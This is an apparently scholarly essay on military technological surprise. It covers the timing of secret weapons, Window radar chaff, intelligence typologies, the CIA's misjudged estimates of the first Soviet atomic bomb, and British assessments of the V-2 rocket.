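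If the army uses each weapon as it is made, it gets 180 weapon-months. If it waits 17 months and then uses its whole stock, it gets 1,200, but the chance that the secret survives that long is only about 43%. The expected benefit is therefore about 513, which is still nearly three times as much. With λ for the monthly rate at which such secrets get out and L for the months the enemy needs to find a countermeasure, the best time to wait is

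T = 1/λ − L/2

or the average life of the secret minus half the time to a countermeasure. Here that is 20 − 3 = 17 months. If the secret lasted only five months on average, the army should wait just two months, and waiting 17 would reduce the expected benefit to about 40 weapon-months.

So patience is a good policy only for a side that can trust its own secrecy and doubts that the enemy will have the same idea. The example leaves out that a large surprise may win a battle when several small ones would not, which is a reason to wait longer. It also leaves out that a country losing the war may not have 17 months to wait.

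A new weapon can also arrive too late, or do too little damage, to be worth the secrecy. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Germany had too few jet aircraft at the end of the Second World War to do much harm to the Allied air forces, and its V-1 and V-2 missiles needed far more potent warheads to change the political outcome. The article gives much more weight to the wooden fins that Japanese engineers fitted to torpedoes so that aircraft could use them at Pearl Harbor. The US Navy did not anticipate this, and the fins emboldened Japanese planners to attack the fleet at anchor. This small technological surprise thus helped make the surprise attack possible, and an American estimate that missed the torpedo also made the attack look less likely.

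Using a new capability for the first time usually reveals it. As Brow points out, other countries then know at least that it is feasible, which may save them years of doubt. But this depends on the victim noticing. The British used an electromechanical device called the Bombe to help them read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, and were careful to act on what they read only in ways that wouldn't give the secret away. They did not declassify the Bombe until the mid-1970s, so its advantage survived years of use.

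After first use, the victim looks for a countermeasure, which may be a device, a change of tactics or both. The time this takes varies greatly. Soviet forces in Afghanistan took about 18 months to adapt to the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles that guerrillas began firing at their helicopters in 1986. Kott, following a study by Miller, attributes the delay partly to junior officers' lack of initiative.

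Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, argues that normalisation usually follows, as people who had thought a weapon revolutionary begin to treat it as an ordinary means of fighting. Before the First World War, many expected that there would be no defence against gas. By 1918, soldiers widely saw it as a threat much like high explosive. Tracy says that not every weapon is normalised, and nuclear weapons plainly haven't been.

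### Window

Window was the British code name for metal strips that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. A metal strip reflects radar waves strongly when it is about half as long as their wavelength. The German Würzburg radars, which guided anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British cut strips about 27 centimetres long. A cloud of strips looked much like an aircraft on a radar screen, and a stream of bombers could drop thousands of these clouds.

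According to the National Academies, the Germans understood the mechanism and the science and had tested a similar weapon themselves. They then stopped the programme because they feared that the British would find out about it and develop it further.

British leaders had the strips by 1942 but held them back for more than a year, partly because they too feared that the enemy would copy the trick and blind their radar. They finally used the strips, code-named Window, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The German defences fell into confusion, and the British lost only 12 of 791 bombers, or about 1.5%.

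Handel called the German decision to stop research on the strips an "ostrich-like irrational policy" and wrote that it cost Germany the defensive battle over its own territory. He was right that the decision was irrational, because stopping German research could not keep the British from having the same idea. It left German engineers with no countermeasure ready and little experience of what the strips would do to their radars. The ban would have made sense if the British had been unlikely to think of the strips themselves and likely to learn of them from German tests, but radar engineers in both countries were working with the same physics.

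He probably overstated the harm to Germany, though. The Germans recovered within months, with looser tactics for their night fighters and an airborne radar that worked at a longer wavelength. The British lost 95 of 795 bombers on a raid against Nuremberg in March 1944, about eight times the loss rate over Hamburg. Window gave the British several months of advantage at a very bad time for Germany, but it didn't by itself decide the air war.

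Handel argued from this case that if an important weapon can be developed, more than one side will develop it, because of "the universal logic of science". He therefore considered it more prudent for a state to assume that its enemy knows as much as it does than to delay research, testing and production for fear of teaching the enemy.

This advice covers research, testing and production, but not the moment of first use. The British broadly followed it, since they developed the strips and kept them ready, and the argument in London was about when to drop them. Whether they were right to wait is harder to judge. By 1943 Germany had fewer bombers to spare for raids on Britain, so there was less danger of retaliation. But the Germans already had the secret the British were protecting, and the delay meant another year of bomber losses.

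Handel's lesson also goes too far if we read it as a forecast. Stealth aircraft are a good counterexample. The National Academies mention in a footnote that the American designers built on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. Both sides had access to the science, yet the United States built the first stealth aircraft. Scientists in two countries may know the same physics while their governments want different weapons and have different amounts of money. The assumption that an enemy can develop what we can is therefore a good guide to which countermeasures to study, but a much poorer guide to which weapons he will have in five years.

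### Unknown weapons and misjudged ones

Kam's list of the causes of surprise put technology under method. Finkel's *On Flexibility* reports that Kam also divided technological surprise into two kinds. In the first, the victim is unaware of an innovation, as the Americans were of the Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor. In the second, the victim knows about the technology or doctrine but fails to understand its impact, perhaps because the enemy uses it in unexpected numbers or in an unexpected way.

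Kam's example of a misjudged weapon is the Sagger, a Soviet-made anti-tank missile that Egyptian infantry used against Israeli tanks in October 1973. He also includes Israel's air attack of June 1967, which destroyed the Egyptian air force in the opening hours of the Six-Day War. Egypt knew that Israel had aircraft that could drop bombs, but misjudged what they could do in a few hours.

The division is useful because preventing each mistake requires different evidence. A spy who steals a blueprint can reveal an unknown torpedo. The Israelis could not have learned from a blueprint of the Sagger how many of the missiles the Egyptians would bring across the canal, or how badly tanks would fare against them without infantry and artillery support. They would have needed information about Egyptian training, and perhaps trials with their own tanks.

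Both of Kam's categories cover weapons that turned out to be worse for the victim than expected. Tracy adds the opposite error, in which a weapon is less effective than its reputation suggested. He studied the first use in Ukraine of four Russian weapons: the Kinzhal and Tsirkon hypersonic missiles, the Oreshnik ballistic missile and the UMPK glide bomb. Observers had misjudged all four, overestimating some and underestimating others.

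A definition of technological surprise that requires harm excludes cases where an enemy weapon performs worse in battle than expected. But a government that overestimated the weapon may already have been harmed by spending heavily on defences it didn't need, or by giving way in a crisis when it could have stood firm. Handel knew that states exploit such overestimates, since he distinguished between hiding a capability and exaggerating one.

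### The Defense Intelligence Agency's four types

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, sorted technological surprises by how the new capability came about. The National Academies printed the DIA's list in a 2009 symposium report and used it again, with new examples, in their 2026 study of army research.

| Type | Examples printed in 2009 | Example given in 2026 |
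|---|---|---|
| Major breakthrough in science or engineering | | American stealth aircraft |
| Secret progress that comes to light | Soviet biological agents | British codebreaking with the Bombe |
| Faster progress than expected | North Korea's nuclear programme | British radar in 1940 |
| New application of available resources | Airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001; roadside bombs in Iraq | German panzer divisions in 1940 |

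Biological weapons are the clearest case of secret progress. Moscow had promised during the Nixon administration to stop making biological agents, but it was still making them more than 21 years later. To understand what had happened, American scientists needed to know that the promise was false, not to discover new biology.

The panzer divisions are an example of a new application. The heavy tanks for which Germany became famous did not reach its troops until 1942. Germany won in France in 1940 by concentrating the tanks it had, together with mechanised infantry and air support, at weak points in the French line. The French could have estimated German tank design perfectly and still missed how Germany would use its tanks.

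Some of the newer examples fit less well. The Bombe stayed secret until about thirty years after the war, so it harmed the Germans without the revelation that the definition mentions. Stealth was a breakthrough, but the programme was highly classified, and Moscow might equally have seen it as secret progress. The National Academies attribute the British success with radar in 1940 to sets with greater range and accuracy. Brow notes that the initial designs were all German and that Germany seemed to have the stronger science, and he also examines how well each country integrated radar into its defences. If the British advantage came mainly from connecting radar stations to control rooms and fighter squadrons, radar belongs in the same category as the panzer divisions.

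Still, the types help in deciding what to do. The committee behind the 2026 study thought that investment in science was particularly suited to dealing with breakthroughs and faster progress than expected. That seems sensible, because a country with good laboratories can tell when a result has become possible. They would have helped less against the hijackers of 2001, who needed no new technology.

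### Surprises that a government should have expected

In 2008 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, divided surprises by how much warning the victim could have had. "Known surprises" are the few developments so important that the country should have anticipated them. "Surprising surprises" emerge, seemingly without warning, from a very large number of other possibilities. Kim's *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise* applies a similar division to nine modern cases. There, a known surprise is one that a country foresaw but did not prepare for well enough or had too little time to answer. An unfamiliar surprise is one that the country had some inkling of but lost sight of while preparing for dangers that seemed more important.

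On this account, even the unfamiliar surprises were not wholly unknown. Lehman (2016), in *“Sputnik-like” Events*, makes a similar observation about the Soviet satellite of 1957 and writes that few technological surprises are totally unexpected. This has limited value for warning, because after the event someone can nearly always find an engineer who predicted it, just as historians of surprise attacks can find the report that came true. Kott points out that the range of modern technologies is so broad that even the richest country cannot afford to investigate every weapon an enemy might build. Analysts could list a thousand possible weapons, including the three that later appear, and still not know which three to prepare for.

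Known surprises resemble the attacks Betts studied that succeeded despite warning, since a country that foresees a weapon but prepares no countermeasure has failed in much the same way. Two of the campaigns he studied also involved known weapons used in new roles. The French knew in 1940 that Germany had tanks, and the Israelis knew in 1973 that Egypt had anti-tank missiles.

Betts starts with an attack and asks why the victim wasn't ready for it, so technical and doctrinal innovations matter to him because they can defeat even a defender who has had warning. In France in 1940, for instance, an earlier alert would have put more men in position, but they would still have been following a plan that did not suit the German one. Handel starts with the weapon, and his account of Window begins with a decision about research made years before the raid on Hamburg. His approach reveals mistakes that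 nobody would find by studying the last weeks before a battle, but it can also make the weapon seem more important than it was, as his claim about the air war over Germany did.

### The same cases under different schemes

In their study for the Hoover Institution (2026), Langan Riekhof and Lin place technology within a wider set of strategic surprises. Their traditional categories include surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and new or newly acquired technological capabilities, such as a country's first nuclear test. They also stress that existing technologies, as well as new ones, can produce strategic surprises, and they present their framework as a starting point for discussion.

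The table below classifies three cases under the four schemes. Kam himself classified the Egyptian missiles, and Langan Riekhof and Lin classified the 1973 war and nuclear testing. The other entries apply each scheme's definitions to the facts, and some are debatable.

| Case | Kam | DIA | Defense Science Board | Hoover Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, 1943 | Unclear | Secret progress | Known surprise | New capability |
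| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Known but misjudged | Faster progress than expected | Known surprise | New capability |
| Egyptian anti-tank missiles, 1973 | Known but misjudged | New application | Probably a known surprise | Part of a surprise attack |

Window fits Kam's account poorly because the Germans knew about the technology and understood its impact so well that they stopped their own work on it. They didn't know that the British had it ready to use. The National Academies also placed Window outside the DIA's four types, treating it as an additional type in which a country inflicts a surprise to protect itself from one. That type describes what the British were doing, but from the German side the case looks like an ordinary example of secret progress.

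The Soviet bomb is hard to classify for a different reason. The Americans understood what an atomic bomb would do and were wrong only about when the Soviets would have one. Kam's second category includes this error only if we stretch "impact" to cover timing. The DIA's scheme has a type specifically for it, and the 2009 text adds that technology transfer often speeds up such programmes. That also fits the Soviet case, since spies had passed American designs to Moscow.

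The most serious disagreement is about the 1973 war. Kam and the DIA would both count the Egyptian missiles as a technological surprise, whereas Langan Riekhof and Lin list the whole war as a surprise attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin also list the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a surprise attack, but the DIA used the airliners as an example of innovative technology. The number of technological surprises would therefore depend on the scheme, as would conclusions about what usually causes them.

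Many of the other differences arise because the schemes answer different questions. Kam asked what the victim knew about the weapon, the DIA asked how the enemy came to have it, and the Defense Science Board asked whether the victim could have prepared. The same event can therefore be classified under all three schemes. An intelligence service most needs to know which judgement was wrong. To avoid these three surprises, the Americans needed a more accurate estimate of when the Soviets would have the bomb, the Israelis needed to understand better how Egyptian infantry would use a missile they already knew about, and the Germans needed to find out whether the British were cutting metal strips.

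## How an adversary's technical capability is estimated

An analyst estimates when a rival will have a new weapon by working out what building it requires and looking for signs that the rival has those things. She usually can't examine the weapon itself, because nobody has built it yet. She asks whether physical law permits the device; which materials, plants and skilled people it needs; which of these is scarcest; how fast the rival can obtain it; what traces the work has left; and what range of dates follows from the answers.

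American intelligence used roughly this method between 1946 and 1949 to estimate how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, traces the method to the army engineers who ran the office where he worked as a scientist. They were used to listing the tasks in a construction project, working out the shortest time each would take, and judging the likely delays. He and the other scientists gradually learned to find the bottlenecks for the engineers.

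### From physics to a range of dates

Estimates of an adversary's technical capability are firmest when they rest on physics. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium forms when natural uranium is irradiated in a nuclear reactor. The American analysts estimated that each ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so at those yields a similar bomb would take 15 to 30 tons of uranium, and a country with only five tons could not make one. Analysts can't tell from physics which of the two routes a rival has chosen, or whether it has started.

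The route a country takes to a bomb determines most of the materials and plants it needs. A plutonium bomb requires uranium ore, a factory that turns it into very pure metal, a reactor, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. The reactor also needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. In the 1940s this meant either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Analysts who base their list of requirements on their own country's project may get it wrong, because another country can carry out the same step differently. The Americans normally used magnesium to make uranium metal because it was cheaper, but the Germans had used calcium.

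Skilled people are harder to count than factories. Two RAND Corporation researchers concluded from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's, according to Time's *Science* pages. Leningrad had the first working cyclotron (a machine that accelerates atomic particles) on the European continent. An analyst can learn from such papers that a country has good physicists, but not what they did after the country stopped publishing.

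If a rival can work on all the tasks needed to build a weapon at the same time, the weapon will be ready when the slowest task is finished. An analyst can therefore save a lot of work by estimating the slowest task carefully and the others roughly. But the rival's engineers also know which task is slowest, and their government will probably spend heavily to speed it up. Analysts may also pick a task because they can measure it, when the slowest task is one they can't observe.

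Analysts usually base their first estimate of how fast a rival can develop a device on their own country's record, which may be the only completed example. This is a sensible starting point, but the second country to build a device already knows that it works and may have stolen the plans. It may also be much poorer. Analysts can't tell from their own country's experience whether these differences will make the rival faster or slower overall.

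An analyst can check her guesses about an adversary's capability against traces of the work, such as purchases, shipments and new buildings. *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950), the record of a congressional hearing, lists American licences from 1943 for the export to the Soviet Union of about 640 kilograms of uranium compounds, 25 pounds of uranium metal and a kilogram of heavy water. These orders suggested an interest in atomic research, but they were far too small to show a bomb programme. Analysts can sometimes estimate quantities from aerial photographs. *Mission to Birch Woods*, an American intelligence memoir, recounts an accurate wartime estimate of a Czechoslovak uranium mine's output, made from photographs taken a year apart.

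Someone has to know which traces to look for, though. At the symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, participants observed that even technical experts may struggle to turn their knowledge into specific indicators for intelligence collectors. And when collectors find nothing, the rival may still have the capability and be hiding it well.

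The analyst should estimate at least two dates for when the adversary will have the capability. For the earliest possible date, she assumes that nothing important goes wrong, and for the most probable date, she allows for ordinary delays. The gap between the dates reflects her uncertainty about how smoothly the remaining work will go. It doesn't reflect her uncertainty about how far the adversary has already got, because a mistake about that would shift both dates in the same direction.

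### An invented ore calculation

Suppose a weapons programme needs 150 tons of ore, and analysts credit the country with 50 tons a year from its mines. They estimate that it will have enough in three years. In fact it also has a stock of 100 tons that they don't know about, so it needs only 50 tons more and will have them in one year. With N for the ore the programme needs, S for the stock and R for the yearly supply, the time is

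T = (N − S)/R

The analysts' formula and arithmetic are correct, but their estimated date is two years too late because they set S, the stock the country already held, at zero. To correct it, they would need to find out what the country bought before monitoring began or what its army captured in a war. More research on the mines would not help, since the figure of 50 tons a year may be exactly right.

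An unseen stock of a material causes a larger error in the estimate when the visible supply is slow. If a country needed 150 tons and its mines produced only 25 tons a year, analysts would estimate six years, but an unseen stock of 100 tons would cut the true time to two. Hidden stocks can therefore mislead analysts most when a country seems desperately short of the material.

Estimating how long the other tasks take can limit the damage from a mistake about the ore. If the country also needs two years to build a reactor, it can't have the weapon in one year, however much ore it has. Analysts who knew this would still say three years, because they think ore is the bottleneck, but they would be wrong by one year instead of two. They could also say that only the ore shortage prevents a weapon in two years, which would be useful for a government to know.

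If the analysts think there is a one-in-four chance of a hidden stock, they would do better to report two dates for the ore, one year if the stock exists and three years if it does not, and explain that they cannot observe whether it exists. The average weighted by those odds is two and a half years, but on their own assumptions the ore would not become ready then in either case.

### What the Americans predicted

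The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical office of the CIA and of the CIA's short-lived predecessor, had to estimate when the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates from the first, a single paragraph in a report on Soviet weapons in general. ORE's analysts had very little evidence, so they relied on American experience and what they knew of Soviet and German science and industry. They warned that any attempt to look ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

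| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) is the fullest statement to the president. The agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent this memorandum to Harry Truman on 6 July. He gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which the Soviets could even "remotely" have completed a bomb, and mid-1953 as the most probable. He expected them to have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if they completed the first in 1953, or at most 50 if they completed it in 1950. He admitted that the project's exact status was still impossible to determine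 and that his analysts had to project from American, British and Canadian experience.

Steury observes that the estimates became more precise and less accurate because the analysts put more and more weight on 1953. The office also gave the subject rather little attention, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, explained in a covering note to the July 1949 estimate that military planners wanted to be safe, so the estimators assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

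### Uranium ore and German calcium

ORE analysts thought uranium was the bottleneck in the Soviet atomic program. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium by weight, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained only 1% or 2%. An Anglo-American trust bought up foreign supplies to keep them from the Soviets. Uranium also seemed easy to measure, because prewar geological surveys gave figures for the deposits. In June 1947 the Americans estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

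Analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. But from December 1946 they had good indirect evidence that something was wrong with their own figures. A chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came to Berlin and reported that his plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. Within weeks other sources confirmed an order for 30 tons a month.

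Lowenhaupt's office investigated what other uses there might be for so much calcium. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. Wartime Germany had used larger amounts, for example in radio tubes and railway bearings, but it hadn't needed calcium of such purity. Calcium used to make uranium metal for a reactor had to be distilled, because even tiny traces of boron in the metal would absorb neutrons and could stop the chain reaction. A metallurgist in Iowa analysed samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for atomic work. In July 1947 an agent with access to the plant's records produced papers for three railway wagons of calcium going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal.

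The Americans then estimated the quantity of uranium from the quantity of calcium. Two atoms of calcium release one atom of uranium from its compound, and uranium atoms are about six times as heavy, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium. Allowing for losses, the Americans assumed two. Thirty tons of calcium a month could therefore produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, or 720 a year. At that rate, all the uranium the Americans believed the Soviets had would have lasted less than four years.

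Either the Soviets were building a factory far too big for their ore, or they had more ore than the Americans thought. The June 1947 estimate accepted the ore figures. It acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but called it "particularly significant" that the known reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the programme was not going well.

Looking back, Lowenhaupt called this hubris, because nobody considered that the Soviets might be planning with full knowledge of their own supplies. Steury suggests another explanation, that scientists used to hard data distrusted reports from spies. But the calcium figures were fairly hard data too. They came from shipping records and chemical analysis, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported them. The geological figures were old and covered only known deposits, so they were better evidence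 of a minimum than of a maximum.

The estimates based on calcium and on ore still conflicted at the time of the Soviet atomic test. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received about 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore figures implied that they probably had 850 tons and at most 1,320. According to the State Department note, the Soviets were hurriedly emptying the deposits in Saxony and would exhaust them in about a year, but the Soviet-run mines in East Germany went on producing uranium until 1990.

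The CIA's belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium probably affected its estimated date for the first Soviet bomb indirectly, by making the whole programme look slow. By July 1948 the agency's geological consultants had persuaded it that its earlier figure for Soviet reserves was too low. Hillenkoetter gave this as his reason for expecting the Soviets to build more bombs. He also moved the earliest date for the first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950, but he did not connect that change with uranium. It makes sense to estimate the date and the number of bombs separately, because a country needs much less uranium for one bomb than for a stockpile of fifty.

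### The wrong kind of reactor

The State Department note also shows how good evidence about one route can mislead analysts about another. By July 1949 the Americans had proof that the Soviets were building a large supply of heavy water. Arneson wrote that if the Soviets planned to make plutonium only in heavy-water reactors, they would not have enough for a bomb before mid-1951. The Americans had not picked up even a low-grade rumour of Soviet reactor-grade graphite, but they did not dismiss the possibility, which is one reason they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date.

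The Soviets were in fact using graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The heavy-water plants were real, but the Soviets did not have even a heavy-water research reactor working until 1951.

Lowenhaupt thought his office had missed a clue. The Soviets had demanded calcium pure enough for a graphite reactor, which tolerates fewer impurities than a heavy-water one. But the clue was weaker than it looks now, because the Americans used very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor once they had learned to make it, and they thought the Soviets might do the same.

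### What the Germans and the spies contributed

At the end of the war, the Western Allies and the Soviets both hunted for German atomic scientists. The Americans and British interned the ten leading ones, but well over a hundred technicians went to the Soviet Union under a few good scientists, such as Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how Western intelligence followed them, mostly by opening their letters home. Analysts located one group in the Urals by comparing its remarks about the weather with weather charts and then working through railway timetables.

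This was clever work, but they learned much more from the letters about where the Germans lived than about the bomb's progress. Interviews after the scientists returned in the 1950s showed that their contribution was uneven. Riehl's group helped produce uranium metal for the first bomb, and he received a Stalin Prize. Other Germans worked on several ways of separating uranium-235 that the Soviets never used in production, and a German mining director who prospected for uranium near Tashkent apparently found nothing useful.

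Soviet search teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the physicist Yulii Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that it had saved about a year. This resembles the stock in the invented example, but the Americans allowed for the Soviets having several hundred tons by 1947, so missing a stock of this size can't by itself explain their error.

Espionage probably helped more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, had passed its secrets to Moscow. According to Burr (2009), spying on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two. ORE believed until at least 1950 that they had gained nothing from it. Its analysts could hardly have known about Fuchs in time, since investigators identified him only in August 1949 (AFSA, 1950). But they could have treated successful espionage as a serious possibility and given an earlier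 date to allow for it.

### The test and the filter paper

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a plutonium bomb of about 20 kilotons, on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government did not announce the test, and the Americans found out only because their Air Force had begun looking for radioactive debris two years before the CIA expected any.

On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filter papers exposed to the air. Northrup and Rock report in the CIA's journal that one paper, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. On 1 August the Air Force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 to 50. A second paper from the same flight gave 153, so the old threshold would probably not have prevented the discovery.

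This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. A chart from the previous day's briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. But the staff at the Washington centre watched the readings over the Labor Day weekend and sent up more planes, which had collected more than 500 radioactive samples by 16 September.

Chemists then had to show that the debris came from a bomb and work out when it had exploded. An atomic explosion creates many radioactive substances that decay at different known rates, so the proportions between them change with time. For instance, half of the barium-140 decays in about 13 days, while half of the zirconium-95 takes about 64. The ratio of barium to zirconium therefore falls by a little over 40% in the first 13 days, and a chemist can calculate the age of the debris by measuring it. Weather experts also traced the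 winds back to Asia. Later the Navy extracted plutonium from rainwater collected in Alaska, and its composition indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

Meanwhile, officials who did not know about the discovery were still acting on the old assumptions. In mid-September the Defense Department's research board ordered a halt to spending on the detection programme, and its chairman then had to reverse the order. On 20 September, according to Burr, ORE produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion three days later in the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, assuring Americans that "this probability has always been taken into account by us".

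### How large the error was and where it came from

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that he didn't think the CIA had been surprised, because its estimate had been wrong by only a few months. The test came about ten months before the earliest date in his 1948 memorandum, but almost four years before the most probable date, in 1953. He had called the earliest date only remotely possible, so it gave little warning, and the senators were right to object when their chairman read out the 1953 date.

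Later writers have both understated and overstated the error in predicting the first Soviet nuclear test. The Wilson Center puts it at nearly three years. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence had expected, citing Hillenkoetter's memorandum, but neither date in the memorandum supports that figure. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives one to four years, which is about right.

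The earliest date was wrong mainly because the June 1947 estimators thought the Soviets had at best just started a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had taken another 31 and a half months to test a bomb. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the estimators called "the absolute lower limit".

But the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding 31 and a half months gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. The analysts had seen indirect evidence of the reactor. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced their theoretical limits on impurities in the calcium with much more realistic ones, because they now had a working reactor to measure. Lowenhaupt's colleagues thought the measurements came from a small mock-up, and by his account their guesses were six months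 late.

Such a close match is partly luck. Wartime devastation slowed the Soviets, stolen designs and German help sped them up, and these effects happened to cancel out. The estimators had also treated the American pace as the worst case, although nothing prevented a country with the designs from going faster.

The late reactor date explains much less of the error in the 1953 forecast. Correcting that date by six months to a year would still leave a most probable date in the second half of 1952 or later. The rest of the error came from the delays the analysts added to the American timetable. Steury thinks they expected these delays largely because they believed export controls had cut the Soviets off from foreign supplies. They also had a report that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was seriously worried about lack of progress. That may well have been true, but a worried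 Stalin was also likely to give the project more men and money.

The Americans got some correct answers by checking the Soviet programme against physics and industry. They could reject Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov's claim in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb no longer existed, because a country that had barely begun to operate a small reactor could not yet have made enough plutonium. They also concluded correctly that the Soviets were heading for a plutonium bomb. But the same checks could not reveal that the reactor had started six months earlier than they thought, or that the Urals held more uranium than the old surveys showed.

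*Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that, after the test, its author wanted to photograph the nuclear sites in the Urals. He persuaded the Air Force's representative on the joint atomic intelligence committee to propose a flight by a B-25 bomber, which would take off from Iran, cross the Urals and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea.

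## How capability estimates go wrong

The Americans who misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb knew what kind of weapon to expect. Many of the British scientists who assessed the German V-2 rocket in 1943 based careful calculations on the wrong design.

### The V-2 and the cordite assumption

The V-2 was a ballistic missile. Its engine fired for about a minute, and then it coasted to its target like a shell. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed nearly 13 tons at launch and carried a warhead of about one ton for some 200 miles. The Germans first flew one successfully in October 1942.

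The British had had a clue since November 1939, when an anonymous correspondent sent their naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned rocket experiments and a research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. But according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, the report covered so many secret projects that some people suspected a hoax.

Agents began to report rocket trials in late 1942, and the following April the government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. Informants' estimates of the warhead's weight ranged from a quarter of a ton to ten tons, so his advisers reasoned from the rockets they knew. Britain's military rockets were small, solid-fuel anti-aircraft missiles. According to *Genesis*, the first chapter of the rocket history *Fire Across the Desert*, Alwyn Crow, who directed British rocket development, and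 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that the only practicable fuel was cordite, a solid propellant, in a thick steel case. A cordite rocket that could carry a heavy warhead to London would probably have needed four stages and might have weighed up to 100 tonnes.

Given cordite, this was a reasonable conclusion. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

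v = u ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, M is its weight at launch and m is its weight once the propellant has gone. The V-2 carried about nine tons of propellant, so M/m was about 13/4, or 3.25. A cordite rocket burns its propellant inside the case, which must therefore be strong enough to hold the pressure along its whole length. Suppose, for illustration, that the case weighs as much as the propellant. Then M/m can't exceed 2 even without a warhead, and at the same exhaust speed the rocket reaches less than 60% of the V-2's speed. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would fly about a third as far, however big it was. Engineers can get round this limit by adding stages that drop away when empty, but the lowest stage has to lift all the others, so the whole rocket becomes very heavy.

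In June 1943 reconnaissance aircraft photographed objects at Peenemünde that seemed to be about 38 feet long and seven feet across. A cylinder of that size holds about 41 cubic metres, and cordite is roughly 1.6 times as dense as water, so a rocket filled with cordite would weigh well over 60 tons. Sandys reported a weight of 60 to 100 tons, with two to eight tons of explosive.

Believers and sceptics both accepted that the rocket would be very heavy, and the believers expected a huge warhead too. Using Sandys's earlier figure of ten tons for the warhead, the Ministry of Home Security calculated that one rocket an hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people. Cherwell concluded that the rocket probably didn't exist. On 29 June he told ministers that the Germans were unlikely to spend their effort on anything so unwieldy, and that the uncamouflaged objects at Peenemünde looked like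 a hoax to hide some other weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys replied that nobody would stage a hoax that would draw bombers to one of Germany's most valuable research stations. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, also believed the rocket was real.

Ministers approved an attack, and on 17 August Bomber Command sent nearly 600 aircraft to Peenemünde. Hunt reports in *Lost In Space* that the British thought they had delayed the rocket by four to six months, while the German general who ran the programme put the delay at four to six weeks.

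Cherwell was partly right. The flying bomb existed and hit London before the rocket did. He was also right that the rocket was a grossly inefficient weapon. The V-2 killed over 2,700 people in about seven months but had little effect on the outcome of the war. The Germans built it anyway, much as Khrushchev later sent missiles to Cuba despite the danger.

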